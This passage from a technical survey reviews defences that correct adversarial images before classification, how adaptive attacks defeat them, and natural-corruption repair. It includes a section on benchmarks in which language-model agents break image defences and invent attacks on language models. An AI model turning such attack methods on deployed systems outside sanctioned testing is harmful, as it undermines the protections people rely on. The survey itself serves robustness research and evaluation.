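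Defense-GAN was harder to attack, because computing a gradient for the whole system requires backpropagating through every step of its search. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that such difficulty only hides the weakness. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its design keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient, whether or not images that fool it still exist.

The reason lies in the repetition. With step size $\eta$, each step of the search updates the latent code by

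$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla_z\|G(z_t)-x'\|_2^2$$

The attacker needs to know how the final code depends on the picture $x'$. Each step multiplies the effect of all earlier steps by a matrix $I-\eta H_t$, where $H_t$ describes the curvature of the error at that point. If the matrix stretches some direction by a factor of 1.1 each time, 200 steps stretch it about 190 million times, so the gradient is enormous and accurate only for tiny changes to the picture. If the factor is 0.9, the early steps barely affect the gradient. It shows how the end of the search shifts slightly, but does not reveal that a somewhat larger change would have sent the search to another digit. Defense-GAN also keeps the best result from several starts, and no gradient describes the jump when a different start becomes the best.

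All of this only makes the wrong labels harder to find by following a gradient; it doesn't make the system label any more pictures correctly. Samangouei and colleagues' own white-box results show the problem. Their Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on the size of the change, yet it fooled their most vulnerable model on only 30% of the pictures and the strongest on under 5%. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with an 8, so a working attack should reach 100%.

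This is one of five warning signs that *Obfuscated Gradients* lists. The others are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random changes fool the system where gradient attacks fail, and allowing larger changes to the image does not make attacks more successful. These signs are good reasons to suspect a defence, but researchers had begun to treat their absence as enough to clear one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object to this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs.

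Defense-GAN's generator can produce some adversarial images itself. A perfect search would leave these unchanged, so they would still fool the classifier, but they failed against the real system because its imperfect search alters them. The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* that reduced accuracy to 55% avoided computing the search's gradient. It used the classifier's gradient at the purified image as a rough substitute for the gradient of the whole system, since a purifier's output resembles its input.

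The paper attributes the surviving accuracy to imperfections in the search, and puts the accuracy of the underlying principle at 0%. This explanation looks right, since a later search by Jalal and colleagues removed almost all of that accuracy.

PixelDefend's developers had dismissed attacks on the whole system as too costly and too hard to differentiate, and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same substitute gradient reduced it to 9%. In all, the paper examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks got past six of them completely and the seventh in part. On the argument from cost, it replies that if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the defence has not become more robust. (The attack on images from the generator ran for 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per picture.)

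### The guided denoiser

The guided denoiser is a U-Net placed in front of a classifier, with no search or randomness. Athalye and Carlini used the code and trained weights released by Liao and colleagues to run ordinary projected gradient descent through both networks. At a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% and could make the classifier output any chosen label every time. Liao and colleagues had measured about 75% accuracy at the same budget against attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

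The two numbers are consistent because they measure different things. Athalye and Carlini consider only the first useful in practice, since a serious attacker would expect a defence and plan for it.

### Secrecy and transferred attacks

A defender can reasonably object that few real attackers have the weights of both networks. *Obfuscated Gradients* accepts that a defender may keep weights and random choices secret, but asks that attackers at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries. Secrecy may give little protection under those conditions, since attackers in the MagNet test needed only home-made copies of the defence. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise anyone who relies on secret weights to test with attacks computed on a copy of the defence rather than on an undefended classifier. A security claim that depends on secrecy can be true, but it is weaker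 than a claim of white-box security because it fails if the weights leak or if an attacker can train a good enough copy.

Most attackers may have to compute their perturbations on some other network and hope that they transfer, but a good score against such attacks is also provisional, because the attacks keep improving. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) tested older correctors against transferred perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, computed on four networks together. The one-step attack got past the guided denoiser 4.9% of the time, while a newer attack designed to transfer better did so 82.6% of the time. For APE-GAN the figures were 32.0% and 74.5%. Neither attack took the corrector into account.

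### The self-supervised purifier

Naseer and colleagues wanted a corrector that would hold up against attacks it had not seen, so they trained it on perturbations that don't aim at any particular label. A fixed network, VGG, supplies features $\phi$. For each training picture the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\left\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\right\|$$

starting from a slightly noisy copy, because the clean picture itself gives no direction to start in. The corrector then learns to undo the damage by minimising

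$$\mathcal{L}=0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+0.01\,\|h(x')-x\|_2+\left\|\phi(h(x'))-\phi(x)\right\|_1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ comes from a discriminator, as in APE-GAN, and the last term is an average over the features. Without the feature term the training didn't converge to anything useful, while dropping the pixel term cost only a little robustness. The network outputs a whole picture. Naseer and colleagues deliberately left out the connection that would add the input to the output, since it could carry the attacker's noise straight through. Liao and colleagues had made the opposite choice.

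Training needed 25,000 unlabeled photographs and 28 hours on four graphics processors. Naseer and colleagues compare this with 52 hours on 128 processors for an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The corrector lowered the success rate of the strongest transferred attack to 31.9%, compared with 74.5% for the best of the seven older defences compared. It also worked with other kinds of vision system. For an object detector under attack, it raised a standard accuracy score from 8.1 to 50.3, but it lowered the score on clean pictures from 59.9 to 54.4.

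There were two adaptive tests. In one, the attacker trained a substitute corrector with a different architecture and computed perturbations on it together with a ResNet. Success rates across six classifiers were between 16% and 30%, compared with 48% to 78% without the defence. These low rates may partly reflect a weak attack, since knowing about the defence barely helped the attacker. For one classifier, the oblivious attack had succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the two adaptive versions reached 16.1% and 18.8%. Naseer and colleagues' attacker used one substitute at a time and ten steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 32 substitutes and 10,000 steps on MagNet.

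In the other test, the attacker had access to the corrector itself, and the defender added a random step before it. ImageNet accuracy was 63.0% under attack with perturbations of up to 16/255, compared with 73.5% on clean pictures and 55.7% for an adversarially trained classifier under attack. This attack also had only ten steps, and it had to force a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, enough for the attack to converge. The 63% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the corrector's robustness than as an estimate.

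### Correctors that make a robust classifier worse

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put correctors in front of classifiers that were already adversarially trained. They attacked the corrector and classifier together, using 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that one of these systems labeled correctly. For the corrector from Naseer and colleagues, they retrained a smaller version.

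| Corrector | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 43.3 |
| APE-GAN | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Guided denoiser | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Naseer and colleagues | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 83.7 | 41.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, trained jointly with a classifier | 82.5 | 43.9 |

All three older correctors reduced the classifier's own robustness, and the guided denoiser removed most of it. An adversarially trained classifier tolerates changes up to roughly the size it was trained on, but the corrector enlarges them before they reach the classifier. In one measurement by Zhou and colleagues, the average total change to the pixels grew from 7.51 before the corrector to 18.68 after it. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same amplification in APE-GAN.

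Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to the training attacks, which take no account of the corrector, even in Naseer and colleagues' method, where the perturbations target only the VGG features. When Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-GAN and the guided denoiser on attacks against the whole chain, both became more robust but remained less robust than the classifier with no corrector. They concluded that the loss also had to penalise the corrector's instability.

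Their method computes a fresh attack on the whole system at every training step to find the change that most disturbs an inner layer of the classifier. Basing the attack on features instead of labels avoids label leakage. The method then trains the corrector to minimise a classification loss on the attacked picture, a pixel-level loss, and the distance between the classifier's features for the corrected attacked picture and the corrected clean one. It gives the last term more weight for clean pictures that the system tends to get wrong. The main version trains only the corrector, while a variant also trains the classifier. Zhou and colleagues then applied the resulting correctors to classifiers not used in training, such as the one in the table.

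The repaired corrector no longer does much harm, but it also brings almost no benefit. The main version makes the classifier 1.6 percentage points less robust than it was alone, and the variant makes it 0.6 points more robust. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, gave a similar result on the classifier used in training, with 43.3% accuracy with the corrector and 44.1% without it. *Obfuscated Gradients* had similarly found that PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier.

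One would expect this if the corrector and classifier together form a single classifier. Training the corrector on attacks against the whole is then adversarial training of the first few layers, with similar computation per step, and the later layers had already been adversarially trained. It would be more interesting to test whether such a corrector could make an ordinary classifier robust, since the appeal of correctors is that the classifier doesn't need retraining. Zhou and colleagues used only classifiers that had already been adversarially trained, so they did not test this.

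### Handing the tests to AI systems

Adaptive tests take expert time because each defence needs its own attack. Most defences are tested only by their inventors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that weak evaluations have often slowed progress, even on small perturbations. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty published defences that failed when retested.

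For that benchmark, Carlini and colleagues collected 51 defence implementations from researchers' own code and 24 tidy versions written as exercises. A language model working as an agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return attacked versions of the pictures. It breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half its value on clean pictures. In results published in July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones.

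In an earlier run, an agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22, but completed an iterative attack on only 11. When a defence had hidden gradients, the agent never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

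These success rates are probably out of date. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although they did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. Image defences have a long record of published attacks for agents to draw on. If agents become reliable at this work, a developer could cheaply run an adaptive attack on a new corrector before publishing it. The agents in the earlier run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful attack would show that the corrector can be broken, but a failed one would be only weak evidence that it is robust, since the agent may not have got the code to run.

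## 2021–2026: corrections computed separately for each image

A trained corrector learns one rule from many pictures and applies it to every input. In 2021, several research groups instead computed a new correction for each picture by gradient descent, after the picture had arrived. Defense-GAN had searched for a latent code in this way. The newer methods search over the pixels directly, so they don't need a generator:

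$$r(x')=\arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_r} S(x'+r)$$

The defender's own budget $\varepsilon_r$ limits the change to any pixel value, and $S$ is a score that the defender can compute from the image. A defender who knew the true label $y$ could lower the loss that the attacker had raised, but would not need a classifier. The score must therefore rely on another source of information about the correct label, and the methods differ mainly in which source they use.

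### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, take the label from the classifier itself. Their layer runs the classifier on the incoming picture, notes the predicted label $\hat y=f(x')$, and changes the picture so that the classifier becomes more confident in that label. It starts from $r_0=0$ and repeats

$$r_{k+1}=r_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_r L(x'+r_k,\hat y)\right)$$

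This is the attacker's gradient step in reverse, with the predicted label in place of the true one. The layer normally takes two steps of $\alpha=0.15$ on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. It has no separate limit on the total change, so it can change a pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255. Computing the correction takes three forward and two backward passes through the classifier.

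Alfarra and colleagues put the layer in front of five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. They reported that accuracy under attack rose by about 19 percentage points on average, and from 60.5% to 79.2% for the best classifier. Two CIFAR-100 classifiers gained about 11 points. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The layer also helped ordinary classifiers against black-box attacks that use the classifier's scores. After 10,000 queries by one such attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.7% with the layer and 4.8% without it. On ImageNet, it was 66.0% with the layer and 21.0% without it.

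### Strengthening a prediction that may be wrong

If the attack has already changed the label, the layer strengthens the wrong label. When its steps work as intended, $f(x'+r(x'))=f(x')$, whereas correcting the image requires $f(x'+r(x'))=f(x)$. The layer therefore can't repair an image that fools the classifier and can only make such images harder to find.

For example, suppose a two-class classifier computes a score $s$ and reports the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for the true class. The layer moves every score 5 units further from zero.

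- **Without the layer**, a small change to the picture lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, and the reported probability falls from 73.1% to 71.1%. The attacker can tell that the change helped.
- **With the layer**, the scores become 6.0 and 5.9, and the probability falls from 99.75% to 99.73%. An attacker who estimates gradients from such small differences can easily go wrong.
- **If the attacker reaches a score of −0.1 anyway**, the layer turns it into −5.1, and the system is now 99.4% sure of the wrong label.

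The guided denoiser also made images easier to classify, but it had learned from clean images which class to favour. The anti-adversary layer uses only the classifier's first prediction to choose the class.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any picture that fools the classifier also fools the defended system. They conclude that the system's worst-case accuracy is at least that of the classifier alone. By the same reasoning, it is also at most that. They defend the layer by arguing that real attackers seldom see inside a model, since commercial services reveal only its outputs. This is a fair point about attacks that need scores, but a service could block those just as well by returning only the label.

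### Reverse attacks

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use information in the image itself to correct it. Their contrastive loss is low when crops of the same photograph have similar features and crops of different photographs do not. Attacks on the label also raise this loss, even though the attacker did not target it, so the defender can try to undo an attack by adjusting the image to lower the loss.

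The method makes several randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the incoming picture and of some other pictures. A small two-layer network turns the classifier's features for each copy into a vector $z_i$. The score is

$$S(x')=-\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[m_{ij}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/T)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/T)}\right]$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if both copies come from the incoming picture and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is a constant. Starting from slight random noise, the defence takes 40 gradient steps to lower the score, with a budget of twice the attacker's. The small network trains on clean pictures without labels or attacks.

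All the classifiers in these tests had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the reverse attack raised one classifier's accuracy from 60.9% to 63.8% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 27.8% to 30.9%.

The score contains no information about classes, so lowering it helps only if the change that makes the crops agree again also restores the right label. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, restoring the contrastive signal raises an upper bound on accuracy, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Even when the reverse attack restored the class, it brought the features only about 10% closer, on average, to those of the clean image.

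Mao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and maximises the classification loss minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the contrastive loss, which leaves the defence little to repair. Larger values of $\lambda$ reduced the defence's benefit but weakened the attack even more, so the attacker did best with $\lambda=0$. They concluded that an attacker gains nothing by taking the defence into account. But their attack does not compute gradients through the 40 repair steps, so they left a stronger attack untested.

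### The 2022 re-evaluation

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that correct the picture or adjust the network separately for each input. The table shows percentage accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control (2/255). The last column compares each defence's time to classify a picture with that of the classifier alone.

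| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Reverse attacks | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Hedge defence | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Stable neural ODE | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Score-based purification | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Latent-distribution training with input repair | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
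| Closed-loop control | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Online self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |

(For closed-loop control, the original paper reported about 50%. The 34.5% comes from a repeat of its test.)

Four of the five defences built on a robust classifier made it worse, and the fifth did not improve it. The remaining four defences added some robustness to classifiers that had almost none. The largest gain, from 0% to 33.7%, came from score-based purification, which adds noise to the picture and uses a generative model to remove it. That is far below what adversarial training alone achieves, and purification took 176 times as long.

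The anti-adversary layer gave no protection against RayS, a simple black-box attack. RayS uses only the returned labels, so the layer's inflated confidence doesn't affect it. With 10,000 queries, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Perturbations computed on the classifier without the layer reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. These results are consistent with the argument that the layer never changes a label.

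To test the reverse-attack defence, Croce and colleagues used the classifier's gradient at the repaired picture, much as in the attack on Defense-GAN, and averaged it over 16 random runs. They repaired pictures in batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the test on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defence because its comparison pictures came from the same batch. But they still reproduced the original results for attacks computed on the classifier alone, so the smaller batch size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

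Croce and colleagues also explain why reverse attacks had appeared to work best against AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the original tests. By default, AutoAttack returns the clean picture when it fails to fool the classifier. Many of the "attacked" pictures given to the defence were therefore clean. When they kept the failed perturbations instead, the defence's accuracy against attacks on the classifier alone fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

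Hedge defence, also from 2021, raises the classifier's loss for all classes at once. This weakens the first prediction, whereas the anti-adversary layer strengthens it. The idea is that a wrong prediction has steeper gradients around it, so it changes before a correct one would. The method took 20 steps per image, and in the re-evaluation the classifier was 2 points less robust with it than without it.

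### Counterattacks on CLIP

Interest in these methods revived with CLIP, a model from OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a truck", so the user can change the classes without retraining.

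Adversarial training costs CLIP much of this flexibility. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested CLIP on 16 datasets after others' methods of adversarial fine-tuning on a small version of ImageNet. With one such method, average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 61.5% to 40.3%. Their alternative, test-time counterattacks, leaves the model's weights alone. With $v(x')$ for the image's embedding, it looks for

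$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\|v(x'+r)-v(x')\|$$

and so pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started. Doing this to every clean picture would cause needless mistakes, so the method first adds random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\tau=\frac{\|v(x'+n)-v(x')\|}{\|v(x')\|}$$

Xing and colleagues found that attacked pictures moved unusually little under slight noise, which they call "false stability". Their method measures this movement as $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, the method treats the picture as clean and classifies it with the noise still on it. Otherwise it takes two gradient steps, or five in the tests with stronger attacks. The final correction is a weighted average of the noise and the results of all the steps. With two steps, the result of the second gets about 87% of the weight.

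The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the 16 datasets. The attacks used ten steps of PGD on CLIP alone, without accounting for any defence.

| Defence | Clean | Attacked, ε = 1/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.4 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Hedge defence | 56.6 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Average over flips and crops | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
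| Counterattack, two steps | 59.8 | 39.2 | – |
| Counterattack, five steps | 56.0 | – | 20.6 |

Results on some datasets differ greatly from the averages. On ImageNet, the two-step version lowered clean accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4%, and the five-step version lowered it to 34.0%. The fourth-largest gain was on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, where accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.1% to 52.9%. Guessing would score about the same, and CLIP does no better than guessing on the clean images. PCAM contributes 3.3 of the 36.5 points of average improvement.

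The anti-adversary layer's gain from 2.7% to 12.0% seems to contradict the argument that it never changes a label. The argument depends on every step raising the classifier's confidence, but a step of fixed size can overshoot and land in another class. This probably happened here, since clean accuracy fell by four points, which means some labels must have changed.

The counterattack's objective contains no information about the correct label. It moves the image's embedding away from its current position, on the assumption that this position is wrong. The information must come from the picture, which still shows the object, and from the encoder's ability to recognise the object once the attacker's finely tuned pattern stops working. Random noise of the same size barely helps, so the direction of the change also matters.

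However, moving an image's embedding away from a wrong answer does not always bring it to the right one. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the repaired embedding can drift towards unrelated phrases or end up closest to the strongest competing class. It can also give inconsistent results when someone flips the image or adds slight noise.

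### Adaptive tests and successors

Xing and colleagues described an attack that takes the counterattack into account but reported no results for it. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) ran two such attacks on six datasets with a budget of 4/255. The counterattack's average accuracy fell from 16.5% under ordinary PGD to 1.3% under one attack and 2.8% under the other. The attacks took less than 0.15 seconds per image.

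The defence can fail even against attacks that don't take it into account. *TTP* (2025) used PGD with 100 steps instead of ten, at the same budget, and measured an average accuracy of 6.8%. It attributes this mainly to the detection step, which classified many attacked images as clean. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AutoAttack at 4/255 on a larger version of CLIP, and accuracy with the counterattack was at most 0.6% on each of four groups of datasets.

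Many successors followed, including *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which adds orthogonal search directions, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), which uses several views of the image. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52.4 points at a budget of 1/255, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

Su and Balogh's defence corrects CLIP's embedding instead of the pixels. It compares the picture's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, it shifts the embedding along that line. On 13 datasets, average accuracy was higher under ten-step PGD at 4/255 (80.9%) than on clean pictures (60.2%).

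Su and Balogh suspected that the attack itself revealed the correct class. An attack that raises the loss for the true label pushes the embedding directly away from the true class, so a defence that finds this direction can move the embedding back along it. They tested this by varying the attack on six datasets, where the defence started at 81.4%.

- With an enormous budget of 127.5/255, accuracy rose to 88.7%.
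- When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, accuracy fell to 54.1%.
- When the attack pushed the embedding away from its original position without using a label, accuracy was 37.5%.
- When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, accuracy was 35.4%.

So more than half of the apparent robustness depended on the attacker using the true label in the most obvious way. Attacks designed for this defence reduced its accuracy to 7.2% and 24.3%.

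*Backdoor as Probe* changes the weights of one layer in CLIP so that an attack's typical effect on the activations triggers a strong signal. When an image triggers this signal, the method takes two steps away from the current embedding, as the counterattack does, and then one step towards the activations typical of clean images. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, average accuracy on 16 datasets rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, but only to 22.3% without the two steps away.

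Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that avoids triggering the signal, and this attack lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. It does not include the correction steps, so an attack on the whole system could well lower accuracy further.

### Compared with a trained generator

| Method | Work for each picture | Training data | What depends on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | one pass through the denoiser | 210,000 attacked pictures and their originals | the attacks and budgets in training |
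| Anti-adversary layer | two gradient steps | none | little |
| Reverse attacks | 40 gradient steps on several copies | clean pictures without labels | the budget, set to twice the attacker's |
| Counterattacks on CLIP | two or five gradient steps | none | the number of steps |

The main advantage of computing a correction for each picture is that it requires no attacked training pictures. The approach still depends partly on the attack, because someone has to choose the settings. Xing and colleagues say that the right number of steps is hard to choose without knowing the attack's strength, and recommend no more than three when the strength is unknown. Their detector also relies on false stability, which they observed in pictures from iterative attacks on the classification loss. *Backdoor as Probe* has only part of the advantage, since it needs 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked pictures,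 though that is far fewer than the guided denoiser used.

These corrections add computing time. On one graphics processor, Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds per image for CLIP alone, 32.4 with the anti-adversary layer and 34.2 with the counterattack. *Backdoor as Probe* took 3.8 milliseconds for a clean image and 57.4 for an attacked one, so its average time depends on how often attacks occur.

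The two approaches also need different access to the classifier. A defender can train a guided denoiser on a substitute classifier. The anti-adversary layer, reverse attacks and counterattacks, however, compute gradients through the protected classifier for every image, so a firm cannot use them with a model it can reach only over the internet.

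## 2018–2026: correcting fog, blur and other natural corruptions

Attackers defeated most of the correctors described so far by computing new perturbations against them. No one designs fog to defeat a corrector, so a system that labels 80% of foggy test pictures correctly should do about as well on new foggy pictures, provided the new fog resembles the test fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made classifiers substantially more stable under slight natural changes to an image.

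The damage is harder to undo, however, because dense fog or heavy blur can destroy detail that no corrector can recover from the image alone. The corruptions in training may also differ from those in real use, so a demanding test uses corruptions that the corrector has never trained on.

### MimicGAN estimates the corruption

Defense-GAN searches for the generated image whose pixels are closest to the incoming picture. If the corruption has turned a white shirt on a black background into a black shirt on a white one, the closest generated image may be a different garment. *MimicGAN* deals with such cases by estimating the corruption along with the clean image. With $G$ for a GAN's fixed generator and $\hat c$ for a small network that imitates the corruption, its main objective is to minimise

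$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\|x'_j-\hat c(G(z_j))\right\|_1$$

over both the latent codes $z_j$ and the weights of $\hat c$. If $\hat c$ left every image unchanged, this would be essentially Defense-GAN's search.

1. All the latent codes start from the same average image.
2. With the generated images held fixed, gradient steps adjust $\hat c$ so that it turns them into something closer to the damaged pictures.
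3. With $\hat c$ held fixed, gradient steps adjust the codes so that the generated images, once $\hat c$ has damaged them, match the incoming pictures better.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The method needs no pairs of damaged and clean images, but it does need a batch of pictures with the same corruption. For faces, 25 were enough. A batch helps because many different corruptions could explain a single damaged picture, but far fewer could explain all 25. The network that imitates the corruption must also stay small, because a deep one could turn almost any generated image into the damaged picture, and the search would converge before finding the right images.

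The table shows the percentage of 500 Fashion-MNIST pictures that a classifier labeled correctly. On clean pictures it scored 91.5%.

| Corruption | No correction | Projection onto the GAN's images | MimicGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel made black or white | 37.0 | 25.5 | 50.4 |
| 70% of pixels set to zero | 25.5 | 15.6 | 46.4 |
| Blurred and inverted | 7.2 | 8.4 | 45.8 |

Projection alone made two of the three cases worse. Estimating the corruption helped in all three, although about half of the pictures still got the wrong label. The method also required manual tuning in the experiments on faces, where the learning rates and the weights of the extra loss terms differed between corruptions.

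### CorrGAN's generators and loss

In CorrGAN, Haque and colleagues train one generator in advance for each type of corruption, and a separate network, the noise classifier, to choose between them. They argue that a single generator can't handle every type, since the change that repairs a low-contrast picture looks nothing like the change that repairs one taken through frosted glass.

1. A detector rejects the incoming picture $x'$ as abnormal.
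2. The noise classifier identifies the type of corruption, for instance from the white patches that snow leaves.
3. The generator for that type outputs the corrective perturbation $r(x')$.
4. The image classifier labels $x'+r(x')$.

Each generator trains on pairs of damaged and clean pictures. Its loss is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+\left\|x'+r(x')-x\right\|+\left\|\mathrm{Hid}(x'+r(x'))-\mathrm{Hid}(x)\right\|$$

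The first term comes from the discriminator, the second is a pixel-level loss, and the third compares the image classifier's hidden features for the corrected and clean pictures. CorrGAN thus combines the two kinds of loss term used in APE-GAN with the guided denoiser's feature-level loss, and it outputs a residual.

The third term above is an interpretation, because the paper prints the formula incorrectly. The printed term, where $x$ is the damaged picture, adds the generator's output to the hidden features of $x$ and subtracts the features of the original. But the generator's output is a grid of pixel changes, which doesn't have the same shape as the features and can't be added to them. The version above fits the paper's text, which describes a difference between the hidden-layer outputs of the generated and original images.

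The definition of $\mathrm{Hid}$ has a similar problem. Haque and colleagues write it as the sum of the outputs of four groups of layers in ResNet-18. In the standard network these four outputs have different sizes, so they can't be added directly. The loss probably sums four distances, one for each group.

The paper gives no weights for the three terms, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess or tune them. If all the weights are 1, the balance between the terms depends on the scale of each quantity and the number of values in each distance. The paper also reports no version trained without the feature term, so the results can't show how much that term contributes.

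### The test on fog and brightness

Haque and colleagues tested CorrGAN with a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures damaged by fog or changed brightness. Each generator trained on 250,000 pictures. For each corruption, they took 50,000 damaged test pictures and corrected only those that ResNet-18 had mislabeled. ResNet-18 then labeled up to 75.2% of the corrected pictures correctly. For both corruptions, this share was more than 10 percentage points higher than with Defense-GAN. The noise classifier correctly distinguished fog from changed brightness in 97.47% of 100,000 pictures.

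These numbers are promising for a repair step that takes a single pass, but the selection of test pictures inflates them. ResNet-18 had misclassified every picture in the test before the repair, so changing a label can never lower the score. The test leaves out clean pictures and the damaged pictures that ResNet-18 had labeled correctly, because Haque and colleagues assume that the errors are already known.

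The comparison with Defense-GAN is also weak. Defense-GAN does badly even on clean CIFAR-10 images. Haque and colleagues also trained a separate Defense-GAN for each of the two corruptions, whereas the original method needs only one generator, trained on clean images. They don't say what data they used to train the separate ones. If they used foggy images, Defense-GAN's search for a matching image would have reproduced the fog.

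A test with only two corruptions is also easy for the noise classifier. The full benchmark has 19 types, several of which look alike. If a picture is both foggy and blurred, no single generator is the right one. Each generator was also trained and tested on the same synthetic corruption, which Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against.

### How much harm correction can afford

The missing pictures matter because correction can also break labels that were right. Let $a$ be the accuracy on corrupted pictures before correction, $\rho$ the share of wrong labels that the corrector repairs, and $b$ the share of right labels that it breaks. Correcting every picture changes accuracy by

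$$(1-a)\rho-ab$$

so it helps only if $b<\rho(1-a)/a$.

Suppose the classifier labels 70% of the corrupted pictures correctly and the corrector repairs 75.2% of the rest. This adds 30 × 0.752 = 22.6 percentage points. If the corrector breaks none of the correct labels, accuracy rises to 92.6%. If it breaks 10% of them, accuracy is 7 points lower, at 85.6%. If it breaks more than about 32% of them (22.6 ÷ 70), the classifier would do better without correction.

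The tolerance for broken labels shrinks quickly as the classifier improves. At 90% accuracy before correction, the corrector can break at most 8.4% of the correct labels, and at 95% only 4.0%. Correcting every image is therefore more attractive in severe weather than on clear days.

A detector reduces the gain from correction but also limits the damage to correctly classified pictures. Suppose it catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the correctly classified pictures. The gain in the 70% example falls from 22.6 points to 18.0, but even if the corrector broke half of the wrongly flagged pictures, the loss would be only 3.5 points. CorrGAN's design may well work for this reason, but the paper reports neither the detector's error rates nor $b$.

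### Enhancement trained for recognition

*URIE* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2020), an enhancer from two years before CorrGAN, had a much fuller test, which measured accuracy on every picture and so already included the broken labels. URIE is a single network for all corruption types that sits in front of a frozen ResNet-50. It was trained only to minimize that classifier's ordinary classification loss, on clean ImageNet photographs and ones with 15 types of corruption.

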